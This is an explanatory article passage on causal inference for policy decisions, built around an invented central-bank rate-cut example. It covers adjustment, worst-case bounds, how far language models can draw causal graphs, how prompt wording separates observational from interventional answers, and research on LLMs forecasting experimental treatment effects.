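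Adjusting for some variables that come before the decision can also cause bias. Suppose a newspaper turns gloomy either when the bank's governor is privately pessimistic, which makes a cut more likely, or when a strike is coming, which puts people out of work. The newspaper influences neither the bank nor employers. If the minister looks only at months with gloomy newspapers, a cut suggests that the governor's pessimism explains the gloom, so a strike is less likely and cuts look better than they are. Cinelli and colleagues note that econometrics textbooks would traditionally have recommended adjusting for such a variable. Something that affects only unemployment, such as a bad harvest, causes no bias whether or not she adjusts for it, and adjusting for it can make the estimate more precise.

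The calculation also depends heavily on rare cases. A bad economy without a cut has a probability of only 0.03, but the formula gives it a weight of 0.3. About three such meetings would occur in 100, which would take a bank that meets eight times a year more than 12 years to hold. If unemployment rose after only one of the three, the minister would estimate the risk in that case at 33% instead of 80%. Her answer for no cut would then be 0.3 × 0.33 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 24%, below the 25% for a cut, and she would make the wrong choice. Even if every other figure were exactly right, an estimate this misleading would come up about one time in ten.

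A language model doesn't solve this problem, because if the minister uses its figure for this rare case, she is relying on the model's causal judgement, which she was trying to avoid.

### Worst-case bounds

If nobody knows what the confounder is, the record still rules some answers out. *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* sets out the method, which Charles Manski published in 1990. The chance of a rise if the bank always cut has two parts, one from the meetings where it did cut and one from the meetings where it didn't:

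P(Y(cut) = rise) = P(rise | cut) × P(cut) + P(Y(cut) = rise | no cut) × P(no cut)

The first part is 169 meetings in 1,000, or 0.169. In the second part, P(no cut) is 0.66, but nobody has seen what a cut would have done at those meetings. The unknown probability could be anything from 0 to 1, so the second part lies between 0 and 0.66. For a cut, therefore,

0.169 ≤ P(rise | do(cut)) ≤ 0.169 + 0.66 = 0.829

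and by the same reasoning, with 150 rises after 660 decisions not to cut,

0.150 ≤ P(rise | do(no cut)) ≤ 0.150 + 0.34 = 0.490.

The minister learns that the risk is between 17% and 83% with a cut and between 15% and 49% without one. The ranges overlap, so she can't tell which is better. A cut could lower the risk by as much as 32 percentage points or raise it by as much as 68. Both countries with identical records fit within these limits.

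For a yes-or-no action and outcome, worst-case bounds on the effect always span 100 percentage points and include zero, so they can never show on their own which action is better. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) therefore describes them as often uninteresting in practice. *Optimizing Patient Placement in Normal Care Units* (2026) calculates them separately for patients with different characteristics and still calls them the most conservative bounds in its analysis.

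These ranges are more useful as a starting point. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) recommends adding assumptions and reporting how much each one narrows the range. For example, the minister might assume that the bank tends to cut when things are going badly, so that meetings with a cut would have turned out at least as badly as the others under either decision. The risk with a cut is then at most the observed 50%, and the risk without one is at least the observed 23%, so the ranges shrink to 17–50% and 23–49%. This assumption is easy to believe, and under it a cut does at most the apparent harm of 27 points, but the sign of the effect is still unknown. If she instead assumes that a cut never causes a rise in unemployment, the sign is settled, but only because she has assumed it.

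### Who draws the graph

Every calculation above except the worst-case bounds needs a graph or an equivalent assumption, which can't be derived from the record. The decision-makers could draw the graph, since they at least know which factors they respond to. If a language model draws it, the minister is trusting the model's causal judgement, just as she would if she asked it for the effect directly.

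Early tests often overstated how well language models do this task because they used textbook graphs that had been online for decades. In *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks*, Srivastava, Nagalapatti and colleagues (2025) found that the models had largely memorised these graphs. Given only the name of a small textbook graph and its list of variables, a model could reproduce all the arrows. They then tested models on four graphs that experts had drawn in recent studies. They scored the models by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of proposed arrows that are correct with the share of true arrows found. A popular method scored 0.93 on a textbook graph about lung disease, 0.54 on a new graph of similar size about Alzheimer's disease, and 0.05 on a 63-variable graph of complications from COVID-19.

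The type of error matters as much as the score. On a graph of how COVID-19 affects breathing, 90% of the arrows the model proposed were correct, but it found only 45% of the true ones, and a missing arrow can hide a confounder. Combining the model's graph with a statistical method that looks for patterns in data raised the best scores to about 0.7 on the three smaller graphs. This is encouraging, but some of the data had to be simulated from the experts' own graphs, and real records are messier.

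These tests used GPT-4 and models of a similar age, so they are a poor guide to what current models know. They are better evidence that a familiar graph can't be used to test a model.

Other systems make the opposite error and add arrows. *InsightFlow* (2026) had a model turn 46 therapy sessions into causal graphs. The model's graphs resembled graphs drawn by people about as much as two people's graphs resembled each other, but they were denser, with an average of 1.06 triangles of linked variables, against 0.40 and 0.14 for the two people. *Causal Modeling of Adverse Pregnancy Outcomes via Adaptive LLM Proposals* (Komarasamy, Mathur and colleagues, 2026) had a model propose many graphs linking nine risk factors to four complications, scored each graph against data on 3,856 first-time mothers, and showed the best ones to the model before it tried again. The final graph contained every arrow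 that experts had drawn, plus others that the researchers consider plausible. But it combines the arrows from all the best candidates, which makes it more likely to include both the experts' arrows and false ones. Scoring against the data can't always identify the false ones, since an arrow from X to Y and an arrow from Y to X can fit equally well.

Extracting a graph from a text that already describes one is easier. In *NoisyCausal* (2026), GPT-4 had an F1 score above 85 out of 100 when the descriptions were clean, and smaller models did much worse. Extraction suits a minister who has written down how her officials make decisions and wants the arrows listed.

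The calculation itself is better left to an ordinary program. CLadder, a widely used test, consists of yes-or-no questions about causes, each with a causal graph and some probabilities, and recent models often get more than 90% right. In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) deleted the graph, the background conditions, or both from the questions. The accuracy of five leading models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points, although the questions no longer contained the information needed for a causal calculation. In many questions about the effect of an action, comparing the first two probabilities gives the right answer. If a model used that shortcut for the bank, it would compare 23% without a cut to 50% with one and advise against cutting.

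*When Many Answers Are Valid, Voting Fails* (2026) points out that choosing what to adjust for is a mechanical task once someone supplies a graph. A graph can have several valid sets of variables, so asking a model repeatedly and taking its most common answer can fail even when many of its answers are correct. A program that checks each set against the back-door criterion avoids this. A formula derived by a standard algorithm is also safer to use than one written by a model. *Verifying formulas for interventional distributions* (2026) explains that finding one valid formula doesn't show whether a different proposed formula is also valid.

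*LLM Cannot Discover Causality, and Should Be Restricted to Non-Decisional Support* (2025) argues that language models should only speed up the search for a graph and should not determine which arrows it contains. That seems too strict when a minister has no data on some of the variables, because judgement has to fill the gap and a model may draw on more relevant text than her advisers have read. A more practical approach is to get probabilities from the models, as *LLM-Augmented Causal Discovery* (2026) does. It has three models estimate the probability that each arrow exists and the probability of its direction, and it disguises the variable names to make it harder for them to recall a textbook graph.

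The right decision can depend on the direction of a single arrow. Suppose the minister's records describe the economy a month after each decision, so that the cuts may have caused the bad conditions instead of responding to them. If they did, there is no back-door path, so she should not adjust for the economy, and the risk is 50% with a cut and 23% without one. If she gives her original graph a probability of p, the risk in percent is 25p + 50(1 − p) with a cut and 38p + 23(1 − p) without one. These are equal when p is 0.675, so she should order the cut only if she is more than about two-thirds sure that her original graph is right.

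## Wording the question for a language model

Instead of doing the calculation, the finance minister could ask a language model what happens to unemployment if the bank cuts rates in June. A well-informed model could correctly reply 50% or 25%, depending on how it interprets the question, so she has to word it to make clear which answer she wants.

### Why a prompt acts as evidence

Developers first train a language model to predict how existing texts continue. A model that does this well has learned which things tend to occur together. Texts that mention an $8 bottle of water are more often about airports than supermarkets, so after the words "the price is $8" the model should predict that the sandwiches are expensive too. Later training teaches the model to answer questions and follow instructions, but it doesn't necessarily stop the model from treating each statement as a clue about the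 rest of the situation.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) describes prompting as conditioning on an observation. The model's continuation reflects the situations most likely to have produced the prompt, including earlier events. If you learn that someone will dig up treasure in Toronto tomorrow, you can infer that the treasure was there yesterday. In another of the paper's examples, the prompt shows that Evan Hubinger has unexpectedly moved out of the San Francisco Bay Area. A model that knows little about him might infer that he wanted to be near his family. A model that knows he grew up there might infer an earthquake. So a better-informed model still draws inferences from the prompt, and they can be stranger.

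In a numerical example from *A Tale of Two Structures* (Alabdulmohsin and Steiner, 2025), 75% of all conversations are about the weather and the rest are fairy tales. Every conversation opens with one of three equally common sentences. Conversations that open with "It is a sunny day" are about the weather only 50% of the time, compared with 85% and 90% for the other two openings. A model trained on these conversations and given "It is a sunny day" should therefore continue with the weather 50% of the time.

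Now suppose that someone forces every conversation to open with "It is a sunny day". People still have the same things to talk about, so 75% of conversations will be about the weather:

P(weather | "It is a sunny day") = 0.50

P(weather | do("It is a sunny day")) = 0.75

The topic is a confounder here, like the state of the economy in the interest-rate example. Alabdulmohsin and Steiner argue that a prompt is an intervention, because the user chose the opening sentence rather than a storyteller. But ordinary training still leads the model to give the 50% answer. The minister's problem is slightly different, because she wants to impose the rate cut, not the sentence about it, but a model that treats her sentence as a clue about the economy will make the same kind of error.

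### Forty products at eleven prices

In *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, Gui and Toubia (2025) tested this with groceries. They chose a top-selling product in each of 40 categories, such as cola, toilet paper and batteries. They gave each product 11 prices, from zero to twice its regular price, in steps of 20% of the regular price.

In a first test, GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, filled in missing details about a shopping trip. When the stated price was higher, it gave higher figures for what the customer had paid last time, the price of a rival brand and the number of days until the product expired. These are reasonable guesses about real shops. But in an experiment that varies only the price tag, none of these details should change, and today's price can't affect what the customer paid last time.

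They then asked the model whether the customer would buy the product, 50 times for each product and price. They also surveyed 1,000 Americans, excluding nine under rules set in advance. The share of these people who would buy fell steadily as the price rose. The model's share of yes answers rose at first and then fell, even when Gui and Toubia left out the price of zero. A shop that relied on the model would conclude that it could sell more by raising its lowest prices.

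*Improving Behavioral Alignment in LLM Social Simulations via Context Formation and Navigation* (2026) found the same inverted U with the larger GPT-4o and examined the model's written reasoning. When the product was free, the written reasoning described the price of zero as a probable pricing error, and the model declined to buy.

One difference between the two groups may have made the model look worse. Each person answered questions about all 40 products, while the model saw one price in each prompt. Gui and Toubia acknowledge this difference. It seems likely to matter, because someone who has just been offered free coffee, and batteries at double the usual price, can guess that researchers made the prices up, whereas the model had no such hint.

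### Ambiguous prompts

Gui and Toubia trace the problem to ambiguous ways of writing prompts, which turn two questions with different correct answers into the same prompt. Their example is a prompt that describes a product, gives its price and asks whether the customer buys. It could mean "What does the customer do when someone sets the price to $8?" or "What does the customer do when the price happens to be $8?" The minister's question is ambiguous in the same way, and its two correct answers are 25% and 50%.

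No model can answer every question correctly if the prompts are ambiguous. Suppose questions q1 and q2 have different answers, a1 and a2, but lead to the same prompt. If the model responds with a1, it gets q2 wrong, and if it responds with a2, it gets q1 wrong. More knowledge or better reasoning can't help, because the prompt doesn't show which question was meant.

The proof is sound, but it assumes that the model gives a single answer. A good assistant could instead give both numbers or ask which one the minister wants. Developers could also train a model to treat every "if we do X" question as interventional, though people who wanted the observational answer would then have to say so. Until a model reliably does one of these things, the person asking has to say which answer they want.

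More detail doesn't necessarily remove the ambiguity. In another of Gui and Toubia's examples, a customer has just read an article about sugar and health and sees cola at $4.99, including a soda tax. The question "Would you buy it?" could now be about the effect of the price, the article or the sugar content.

### Telling the model about the lottery

Gui and Toubia's remedy is to describe the experiment in the prompt. They told the model that the price came from a random draw, what the lowest and highest possible prices were, and that the customer saw only one price and didn't know about the draw. Researchers usually hide these details from human participants, who might otherwise try to give the answers the researchers want.

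With the new wording, the average gap between the model's share of buyers and the survey's share at each price fell from 53.2 to 39.7 percentage points for GPT-4o mini. The original wording did worse than answering 50% every time, which could never be off by more than 50 points. The new wording reduced the error in every model tested, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.1, by between 1% and more than 60%.

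The comparison is flawed because the two wordings also gave the model different roles. It was a customer in the original and an expert in predicting customers in the new one, so some of the gain may come from the change of role. *Improving Behavioral Alignment* suggests that information about the experiment matters too. It kept the original prompt and only added an introduction explaining that the study varied the prices. GPT-4o then treated a zero price as a real offer, and its share of buyers fell steadily from almost 100% at the lowest prices to about 40% at the highest.

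Gui and Toubia also trained GPT-4o mini further on their survey results. They split the products into four groups, including drinks and snacks, then trained the model on three groups and tested it on the fourth. In a second version, they added 10,000 Amazon purchase records, which leave out products that people looked at but didn't buy. The table gives the average error for each combination.

| Further training | Error when asked with the original wording | Error when told about the random prices |
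|---|---|---|
| None | 0.532 | 0.397 |
| Survey, original wording | 0.134 | 0.128 |
| Survey, told about the random prices | 0.130 | 0.113 |
| Survey and Amazon, original wording | 0.233 | 0.126 |
| Survey and Amazon, told about the random prices | 0.145 | 0.120 |

Training on experimental results helped far more than changing the wording, though few people who need an answer have such results. With survey data alone, telling the model in both training and testing that the prices were random cut the error from 0.134 to 0.113. Wording mattered more when the training data also included the Amazon records. The error then rose to 0.233 with the original wording, but it was only 0.126 when the same model was asked with the new wording. The model had evidently learned from the survey how people respond to prices, and the wording determined whether it used that or the shopping records.

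### Why more background helped and then hurt

Another way to keep a model from guessing the rival brand's price is to state it. Gui and Toubia tried this for Coca-Cola with 500 simulated customers, setting the rival's price at $8.26, Coca-Cola's own regular price. The customers then bought Coca-Cola if it cost no more than the rival and otherwise didn't. Real shoppers often don't know what the other brand costs. Stating the price stopped the model from guessing it but made the simulated customers pay too much attention to it, an effect psychologists call focalism.

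To find out how much background is best, Gui and Toubia used an earlier survey in which people had answered the same price questions and many questions about themselves. They gave the model increasingly detailed descriptions of each person. With 14 facts, such as age, income and religion, the average error was 0.225. Adding a score for how freely the person spends money cut it to 0.097. Almost every later addition raised the error. It was 0.203 with 25 facts, including attitudes to the environment, and adding five personality scores brought it to 0.193.

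Gui and Toubia suggest focalism as the reason. That is plausible, but they added the facts in a single order, so the results don't separate the effect of a longer description from the effect of particular facts. Much of the increase in error came from adding the score for financial risk-taking, which raised it from 0.099 to 0.141, and a model might simply overestimate how much financial caution affects soup purchases. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), a review of psychological research with language models, describes the same dilemma. Models tend to treat an experimental prompt as a request for a plausible scenario, so they change the background along with the treatment, but when the prompt fixes the background, they give it too much weight.

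The minister isn't asking the model to play a shopper, so focalism is less of a concern. She should still be selective about what goes in the prompt. The facts that influenced the bank's decision belong there, but a page of other economic news may only distract the model.

### Five ways to word one policy question

The table gives five ways to ask about the bank. Each prompt would then ask how likely unemployment is to rise, once for a cut and once for no cut. The figures are the correct answers in the invented country.

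| Wording | If the bank cuts | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| "If the bank cuts rates in June …" | 50% or 25% | 23% or 38% |
| "Suppose a trial assigned the bank to cut rates in June …" | 25% | 38% |
| "Suppose the officials draw lots in June, and the result is a cut …" | 25% | 38% |
| "The officials respond only to the state of the economy, which is bad. If they cut rates in June …" | 60% | 80% |
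| "Estimate P(rise \| do(cut)) for June …" | 25% | 38% |

A plain "if" doesn't specify whether the question is observational or interventional. Its advantage is that it sounds normal, so the model can draw on what people have written about rate cuts. It fails when the model takes the cut as a sign of trouble, and the answer may not show that this has happened. "If the bank were to cut" sounds more like an intervention to many readers, but the change of verb is only a weak signal.

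Mentioning a trial indicates that the bank's judgement didn't determine the action. This works best in medicine, where many real trials have been reported and the model may have been trained on a relevant one. But the answer may then describe the trial's participants instead of your patient, and trial staff may have made sure that participants took every pill. Nobody runs trials on central banks, so the wording is odd for the minister's question.

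A lottery makes it even clearer that the decision carries no information about the economy, but the premise can be so strange that the model describes a strange world. A central bank that publicly drew lots would alarm investors, and a model might reasonably infer that the country was already in political crisis. The Bay Area earthquake example involved the same kind of inference. The free groceries example failed similarly, because the implausible price led the model to look for a catch.

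Suppose the model thinks there is a 50% chance that a bank drawing lots is in a country in crisis, where unemployment rises 90% of the time whatever the bank does. Its answers will be

with a cut: 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 57.5%

without a cut: 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.38 = 64%

Both forecasts are far too high, and the benefit of a cut has shrunk from 13 points to 6.5. But the advice is still right, because both questions contained the lottery. If the minister had mentioned it only when asking about the cut, she would have compared 57.5% with a cut to 38% without one and decided against cutting. So an unusual premise should appear in both questions.

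Listing the reasons for the decision works if the list is complete and the model treats it as complete. The model is most likely to infer other reasons when the action doesn't fit the ones listed, as when the economy is bad and the bank doesn't change rates. The model may also give the listed reasons too much weight because the prompt mentions them.

Do-notation specifies which reading the minister wants, as long as the model knows the notation, but not what kind of cut she means or how the public hears of it. A model may also write "do" in its answer and still give the number usually observed after a cut, because naming a quantity is easier than estimating it. *Mathematical Reasoning via Intervention-Based Time-Series Causal Discovery* (2026) uses prompts of the form "Assume mastery of" a concept as do-operations on a model that solves mathematics problems. It warns that the answers may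 not match those under an ideal intervention, and it has to assume a limit on how much the two differ.

These wordings work better together. The minister could state the officials' reasons and then use some dull event, unrelated to the economy, to settle the decision:

"The economy is in bad shape, and the officials have considered nothing else. The committee is evenly split, and the vote depends on which member is off sick that day. The public doesn't know this. How likely is unemployment to rise if the member who opposes a cut is off sick and the bank cuts rates? How likely is it to rise if the member who favours a cut is off sick and the bank leaves rates alone?"

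An illness serves the same purpose as the lottery without suggesting a crisis. This wording follows from the arguments above, but it still needs testing on the model she plans to use. The wording also describes a close vote, so the answer may not apply to a cut that a government forces on a united committee.

### What newer models do with the wording

In *Evaluating Interventional Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models*, Kasetty, Mahajan and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models understand interventions. They described small causal graphs in words, such as "A causes B" and "A causes C", told the model that someone had performed a perfect intervention on one variable, and asked which causal relations still held. With random letters as variable names, GPT-4 Turbo scored between 93% and 100% across the graphs and interventions. Llama 2, an open model from Meta, scored between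 16% and 69%.

Leading models could therefore already work out the consequences when the prompt included the graph and an explicit statement that there was an intervention. The prompt in the grocery experiment included neither. The minister needs a model to recognize, without being told, that a question calls for the interventional reading.

Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, come close to testing this on current models. They asked 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic to write code that predicts outcomes from past records. In one task, staff at a child-protection hotline decide which calls to investigate, and need to know how likely a child is to be reported again without an investigation. The records include children whose families got help after an investigation. A predictor trained on all the records will rate some children as safe because past investigations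 protected them, much as the pneumonia model rated asthmatic patients as safe. One solution is to train only on calls that staff didn't investigate, if the records contain everything that influenced both their decisions and the outcomes. The other tasks concerned health-care costs and the earnings of people who might join a job-training programme.

Zhang and Coston used seven versions of each prompt, sent each version 30 times, and counted how often the code estimated the outcome without the intervention. The table shows the results for three of the versions. The older group of models includes GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The newer group, tested in September 2026, includes GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1.

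| Help in the prompt | Models | Child protection | Health care | Job training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Older | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| None | Newer | 23% | 2% | 78% |
| Plain description of how the decision affects outcomes | Older | 51% | 57% | 51% |
| Plain description of how the decision affects outcomes | Newer | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Potential-outcome notation and the assumption needed | Older | 93% | 96% | 99% |
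| Potential-outcome notation and the assumption needed | Newer | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Without help, even the newer models usually estimated the wrong quantity in two of the three tasks. They did best on the job training task, whose records come from a dataset that economists have used for decades to study causal methods. Zhang and Coston suspect that this literature was in the models' training data.

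A few plain sentences were enough for the newer models, while the older ones mostly needed the notation. But the plain version gave a strong hint by mentioning that the outcome might depend on the decision, because an investigation could protect the child. Only someone who had already noticed the problem would know to include that hint.

The newer models often spotted the problem too and still wrote the wrong code. With no help in the prompt, this happened in 57% of the child-protection responses and 40% of the health-care ones. Most of these child-protection responses warned that the predictions reflected past decisions, not what would happen without an investigation. Someone who ran the code without reading the rest of the reply would miss the mistake. When Zhang and Coston simply told the newer models to train on the cases without the intervention, only 21% of the replies named any assumption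 that this method needs.

These results come from coding tasks, so the same models may behave differently when a minister asks for a number. They suggest that a current model can often take the interventional reading once a prompt explains why past decisions matter, but that it is unwise to rely on the model to raise the point and act on it without such a prompt.

### Checking the answer against harmless paraphrases

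Suppose the minister asks the plain question and gets 44%, then adds the lottery to the question and gets 37%. The added wording may have changed how the model interpreted the question, or the model may give slightly different numbers whenever the wording changes.

Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, show how easily we can be misled by changing one fact in a prompt and comparing the answers. When they changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9% of them. When they left the gender alone and paraphrased one sentence of each question, it changed 14.1% of its answers, so the first figure alone is not good evidence of gender bias. They link this to versions of a treatment, since an edit to a prompt always changes the wording as well as the fact. They then re-examined an earlier study that had found medical models sensitive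 to patients' gender and style of writing, and only 5 of its 120 tests remained significant when they used paraphrases as the baseline. With the same method, they also found a clear gender bias in how a model guessed people's occupations from their biographies.

Harmless changes to a question affect some models more than others. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) gave causal reasoning problems to 46 models and 142 people, and minor changes to a prompt often produced errors in both. In *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (2026), changing the content of causal problems barely affected the newer and larger models but affected the older and smaller ones much more. The minister should therefore measure how much such changes affect the model she is using.

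She can adapt Yang and colleagues' method as follows.

1. Write five versions of the plain question and five of the interventional one. The five should differ in ways that don't matter, such as word order or "joblessness" for "unemployment". They should keep the phrase that describes how the cut comes about, because changing "cuts" to "were to cut" may change the reading.
2. Make the edits about the same size in both sets, since larger edits tend to move answers more.
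3. Ask each version several times in separate conversations and average the answers. Ask for probabilities, because a shift from 95% to 85% doesn't show up in a yes-or-no answer.
4. Compare the gap between the two sets with the variation within each.

Suppose the plain versions give 48%, 52%, 45%, 55% and 50%, and the interventional ones give 27%, 22%, 31%, 24% and 26%. The averages are 24 points apart, while the answers within each set differ by at most 10 points, so the wording has clearly changed the answer. If the plain versions had given 41%, 36%, 47%, 38% and 43%, and the interventional ones 42%, 35%, 43%, 38% and 37%, the averages would differ by only 2 points, well within the spread of each set.

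A placebo, meaning an "if" clause that changes nothing, is another useful baseline. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) had models forecast events in a computer strategy game, where the researchers could go back to a saved game, change something and see what happened. Claude Opus 4.5 had a squared error of 0.169 on the ordinary questions and 0.165 with a placebo clause added, so the word "if" had little effect by itself. When the clause described a real change, a civilisation's switch to a republic, the error was 0.360. That is worse than the 0.25 someone would get by answering 50% every time, so a large response isn't necessarily a good one.

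When the two sets of answers agree, the paraphrase check can't show whether the model is giving the interventional answer to both questions, giving the observational answer to both, or finding no confounder. To find out which, the minister can use Gui and Toubia's fill-in-the-blank test and ask about something that happened before the decision. She asks how likely it is that the economy was in bad shape in May given a cut in June, and then how likely it is given no cut in June.

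A cut in June can't change the economy in May. If her wording has produced the interventional reading, the model should answer 30% with or without a cut. If it answers 79% with a cut and 5% without one, it is still treating the decision as evidence about May. She then needs to state the officials' reasons more fully or choose a more believable outside cause. Passing the test doesn't guarantee that the model makes the same assumptions about May when it forecasts unemployment, but failing it is a good reason not to use the forecast as advice.

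## How well language models predict the effects of actions

A model can interpret a question as interventional and still estimate the effect wrongly. To measure how often this happens, researchers need cases where they know the true effect. For most decisions, nobody learns it because only one potential outcome occurs. Researchers therefore mainly ask models to predict the results of randomised trials, or build artificial worlds in which they can run the same situation with and without the action.

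### Economics trials with unpublished results

Economists often register a trial before running it, with a plan that describes the treatment, the participants and the outcomes they will measure. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave such plans to six models and asked them to forecast the effects. The trials included tests of an AI tutor in schools, training to help small hotels and restaurants in Cusco waste less food, and whether talking to an AI makes people less lonely. In one question, the models were asked by how many percentage points eight pricing treatments, taken together, would change the chance that a randomised visitor to a shop buys something.

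Vivalt measured errors in standard deviations, a unit based on how much the outcome varies from person to person. For a yes-or-no outcome that happens half the time, one standard deviation is 50 percentage points. The table shows the errors of the newest model, GPT-6 Astra, on 862 questions from 21 papers that came out from May 2026 onwards. For comparison, it includes the errors from always predicting the average effect found in the other papers.

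| Forecast | Median error | Average error | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.053 | 0.098 | 0.021 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.082 | 0.122 | 0.035 |

A median error of 0.053 is less than 3 percentage points on that yes-or-no outcome. The average error is nearly twice as large because the models did very badly on a few papers. Predicting no effect in every trial would have given a squared error of 0.040, and Astra's was a little over half that. Part of Astra's remaining error comes from the trials, whose results differ from the true effects by chance. On the 538 questions where Vivalt could allow for this, Astra's squared error fell to 0.015, compared with 0.032 for the other papers' average.

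Recent models differ little in accuracy. On the same 862 questions, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 all had squared errors between 0.022 and 0.024. Only GPT-5.1, the oldest of the six models by training date, was clearly worse, at 0.030.

The average of the other papers is an easy baseline to beat, because it mixes outcomes as different as shop prices and exam scores. Predictions based on several earlier studies of the same treatment should be better. Vivalt had an older collection of such studies, covering 47 treatment-outcome pairs, such as cash payments to families and school enrolment. Predicting each study from the others on the same pair gave a median error of 0.093, but the effects in that collection were larger and so harder to predict in absolute terms. After Vivalt scaled them down to match the new trials, the squared error was 0.035, compared with 0.021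 for Astra, and the difference was not statistically significant. Her benchmarks also don't include human forecasts of the same trials, so the test doesn't show whether Astra would beat an economist who had read the plan.

The models' uncertainty estimates were fairly accurate. Vivalt asked the models for a range that should contain the result 80% of the time. The ranges from five of the models contained it between 75% and 83% of the time, and those from GPT-5.1 contained it 65% of the time. Forecasts with wider ranges also tended to have larger errors, so a decision-maker can treat a wide range as a warning. Astra's forecasts were slightly too spread out. When its forecast was higher by 0.10 standard deviations, the reported effect was higher by about 0.086.

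### Safeguards against leaked results

A model that had already seen a trial's results would look like a good forecaster. Vivalt therefore used only papers whose findings seem to have become public after a model's training data ended, and gave the models no web access. She also searched seminar abstracts, slides, authors' CVs and news reports for earlier hints of the results, and dropped the whole paper if she found any. She excluded an experiment with risk scores in child-protection investigations because one of its researchers had told the media about a finding that might have come from the experiment.

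The models also had to report any result they remembered. They reported none for the 39 papers that had passed the earlier checks, but they reported some for papers that Vivalt had already excluded. This is reassuring because it shows that models can notice a leak, though they may not always do so.

If results had leaked to the models, some papers would look suspiciously easy to forecast. Vivalt removed each model's best-forecast papers one by one, up to about half of the sample, and the models still beat forecasts based on the average of the remaining papers. Some papers' plans contained pilot results, such as the plan for a study of racial discrimination in nursing-home admissions, which gave gaps of 15, 11 and 20 percentage points. When Vivalt excluded these papers, Astra's squared error was 0.023, against 0.038 for forecasts based on the other papers' average, so pilot results don't explain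 its advantage.

Selection is harder to deal with. Claude Opus 5 drafted questions from the plans and Astra reviewed them, producing 14,103 questions from 39 papers. Vivalt could use only 1,459 of them, from 36 papers. Most of the others had no clear match among the published results, and some results didn't convert into standard deviations. She acknowledges that trials with detailed plans may be the easiest to forecast, and the models tended to do better when the plan was longer. This suggests that forecasts for vague policy questions would be worse than her figures imply.

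### Simulated survey respondents

Researchers can have a model play the participants in an experiment instead of asking it for the effect directly. The model answers as each of many imaginary people, only some of whom have seen a message, and the predicted effect is the difference between the two groups' average answers.

The psychologist Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues tested this method in a study published in *Nature* in 2026. They had GPT-4 play the respondents in 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 469 effects and 119,330 participants. The predicted effects correlated strongly with the real ones, and GPT-4 did about as well as the pooled forecasts of a group of people. The correlation stayed high for experiments that nobody had published or posted online by the time GPT-4's training data ended. It was lower in 15 "megastudies", large experiments that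 compare many treatments at once, but still similar to that of pooled expert forecasts.

GPT-4 was much worse at predicting the size of the effects. Bickley, an economics researcher at Queensland University of Technology, writes in a commentary on the study that the predicted effects were about twice as large as the real ones. This matters when someone has to decide whether an action is worth its cost. Suppose a health department is considering two letters about vaccination, and a letter is worth sending only if it raises uptake by at least 5 percentage points. The model predicts a rise of 8 points for one letter and 4 for the other. If both predictions are double the true effects, the model has picked the better letter, but that letter raises uptake by only 4 points, so the department should send neither.

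Someone who knew that the forecasts were double the true effects could halve them, but the right correction may differ between models and topics. Astra's forecasts in Vivalt's test needed much less shrinking. This may reflect progress since GPT-4, or it may be because Vivalt asked for effects directly and used a different set of trials. Bickley also reports that GPT-4's predictions and human forecasts combined were more accurate than either alone.

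### Realistic answers and wrong effects

Often nobody has run an experiment to test the predictions against, so researchers check whether the simulated people answer like real ones. Li and Ji (2026) show in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* that this check can mislead.

A simulation that predicts people's opinions more accurately can be worse at predicting what changes them. Suppose real people's average support for a carbon tax is 50 out of 100 if they haven't read a certain message and 52 if they have. One simulation predicts 40 and 42. Both numbers are 10 points too low, but the predicted effect, a rise of 2 points, is exactly right. Another simulation predicts 51 and 49. These are off by only 1 and 3 points, but they wrongly imply that the message lowers support.

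Li and Ji used an experiment in which researchers randomly assigned 59,508 people in 62 countries to one of 11 messages or exercises about climate change, or to none. The researchers measured belief in climate change, support for climate policies, and how many trees, up to eight, people earned by working on a task. Three small, older models (GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku) each simulated every participant from a prompt that included the person's age, country, education, politics and possessions. Li and Ji compared the models with two simple regression methods that predicted the same outcomes from the same characteristics, and converted every outcome to a scale from 0 to 100.

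| | Average error for a person's answer | Average error for a treatment's effect |
|---|---|---|
| Three language models | 24.3–26.1 points | 8.7–9.4 points |
| Two regression methods | 23.0–23.7 points | 4.3–4.4 points |

The models predicted individual answers almost as well as the regressions, but their errors for the effects were twice as large. The table shows that a model can reproduce people's answers well and still be poor at predicting what changes them. However, the comparison favors the regressions, because Li and Ji fitted them separately to each group in the experiment, using data from people who had received each message. Nobody deciding whether to send a message would have such data, so the table doesn't show that a decision-maker should use a regression instead of a language model.

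Making a model's answers more realistic could make its predictions of effects less accurate. When Li and Ji added the real answers of six similar people to the prompt, all three models had their lowest errors on individual answers, but the error in the predicted effects increased in eight of nine cases. For tree planting, Claude 3 Haiku's error in the predicted effect rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points. In another version, they told the model to work out the person's values and beliefs before answering. This reduced the errors in the predicted effects to between 5.4 and 5.8 points, but a researcher who chose prompts by how realistic the answers were would not reliably have picked this version.

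The models seem to have overestimated how closely behaviour follows belief. The correlation between belief in climate change and the number of trees planted was 0.11 among the real participants, 0.39 among the people GPT-4o mini simulated, and 0.75 when the prompt asked about values first. When Li and Ji rewrote some messages to argue against climate action, the predicted effects on belief and policy support generally moved in the right direction, but the predicted effects on tree planting followed no consistent pattern.

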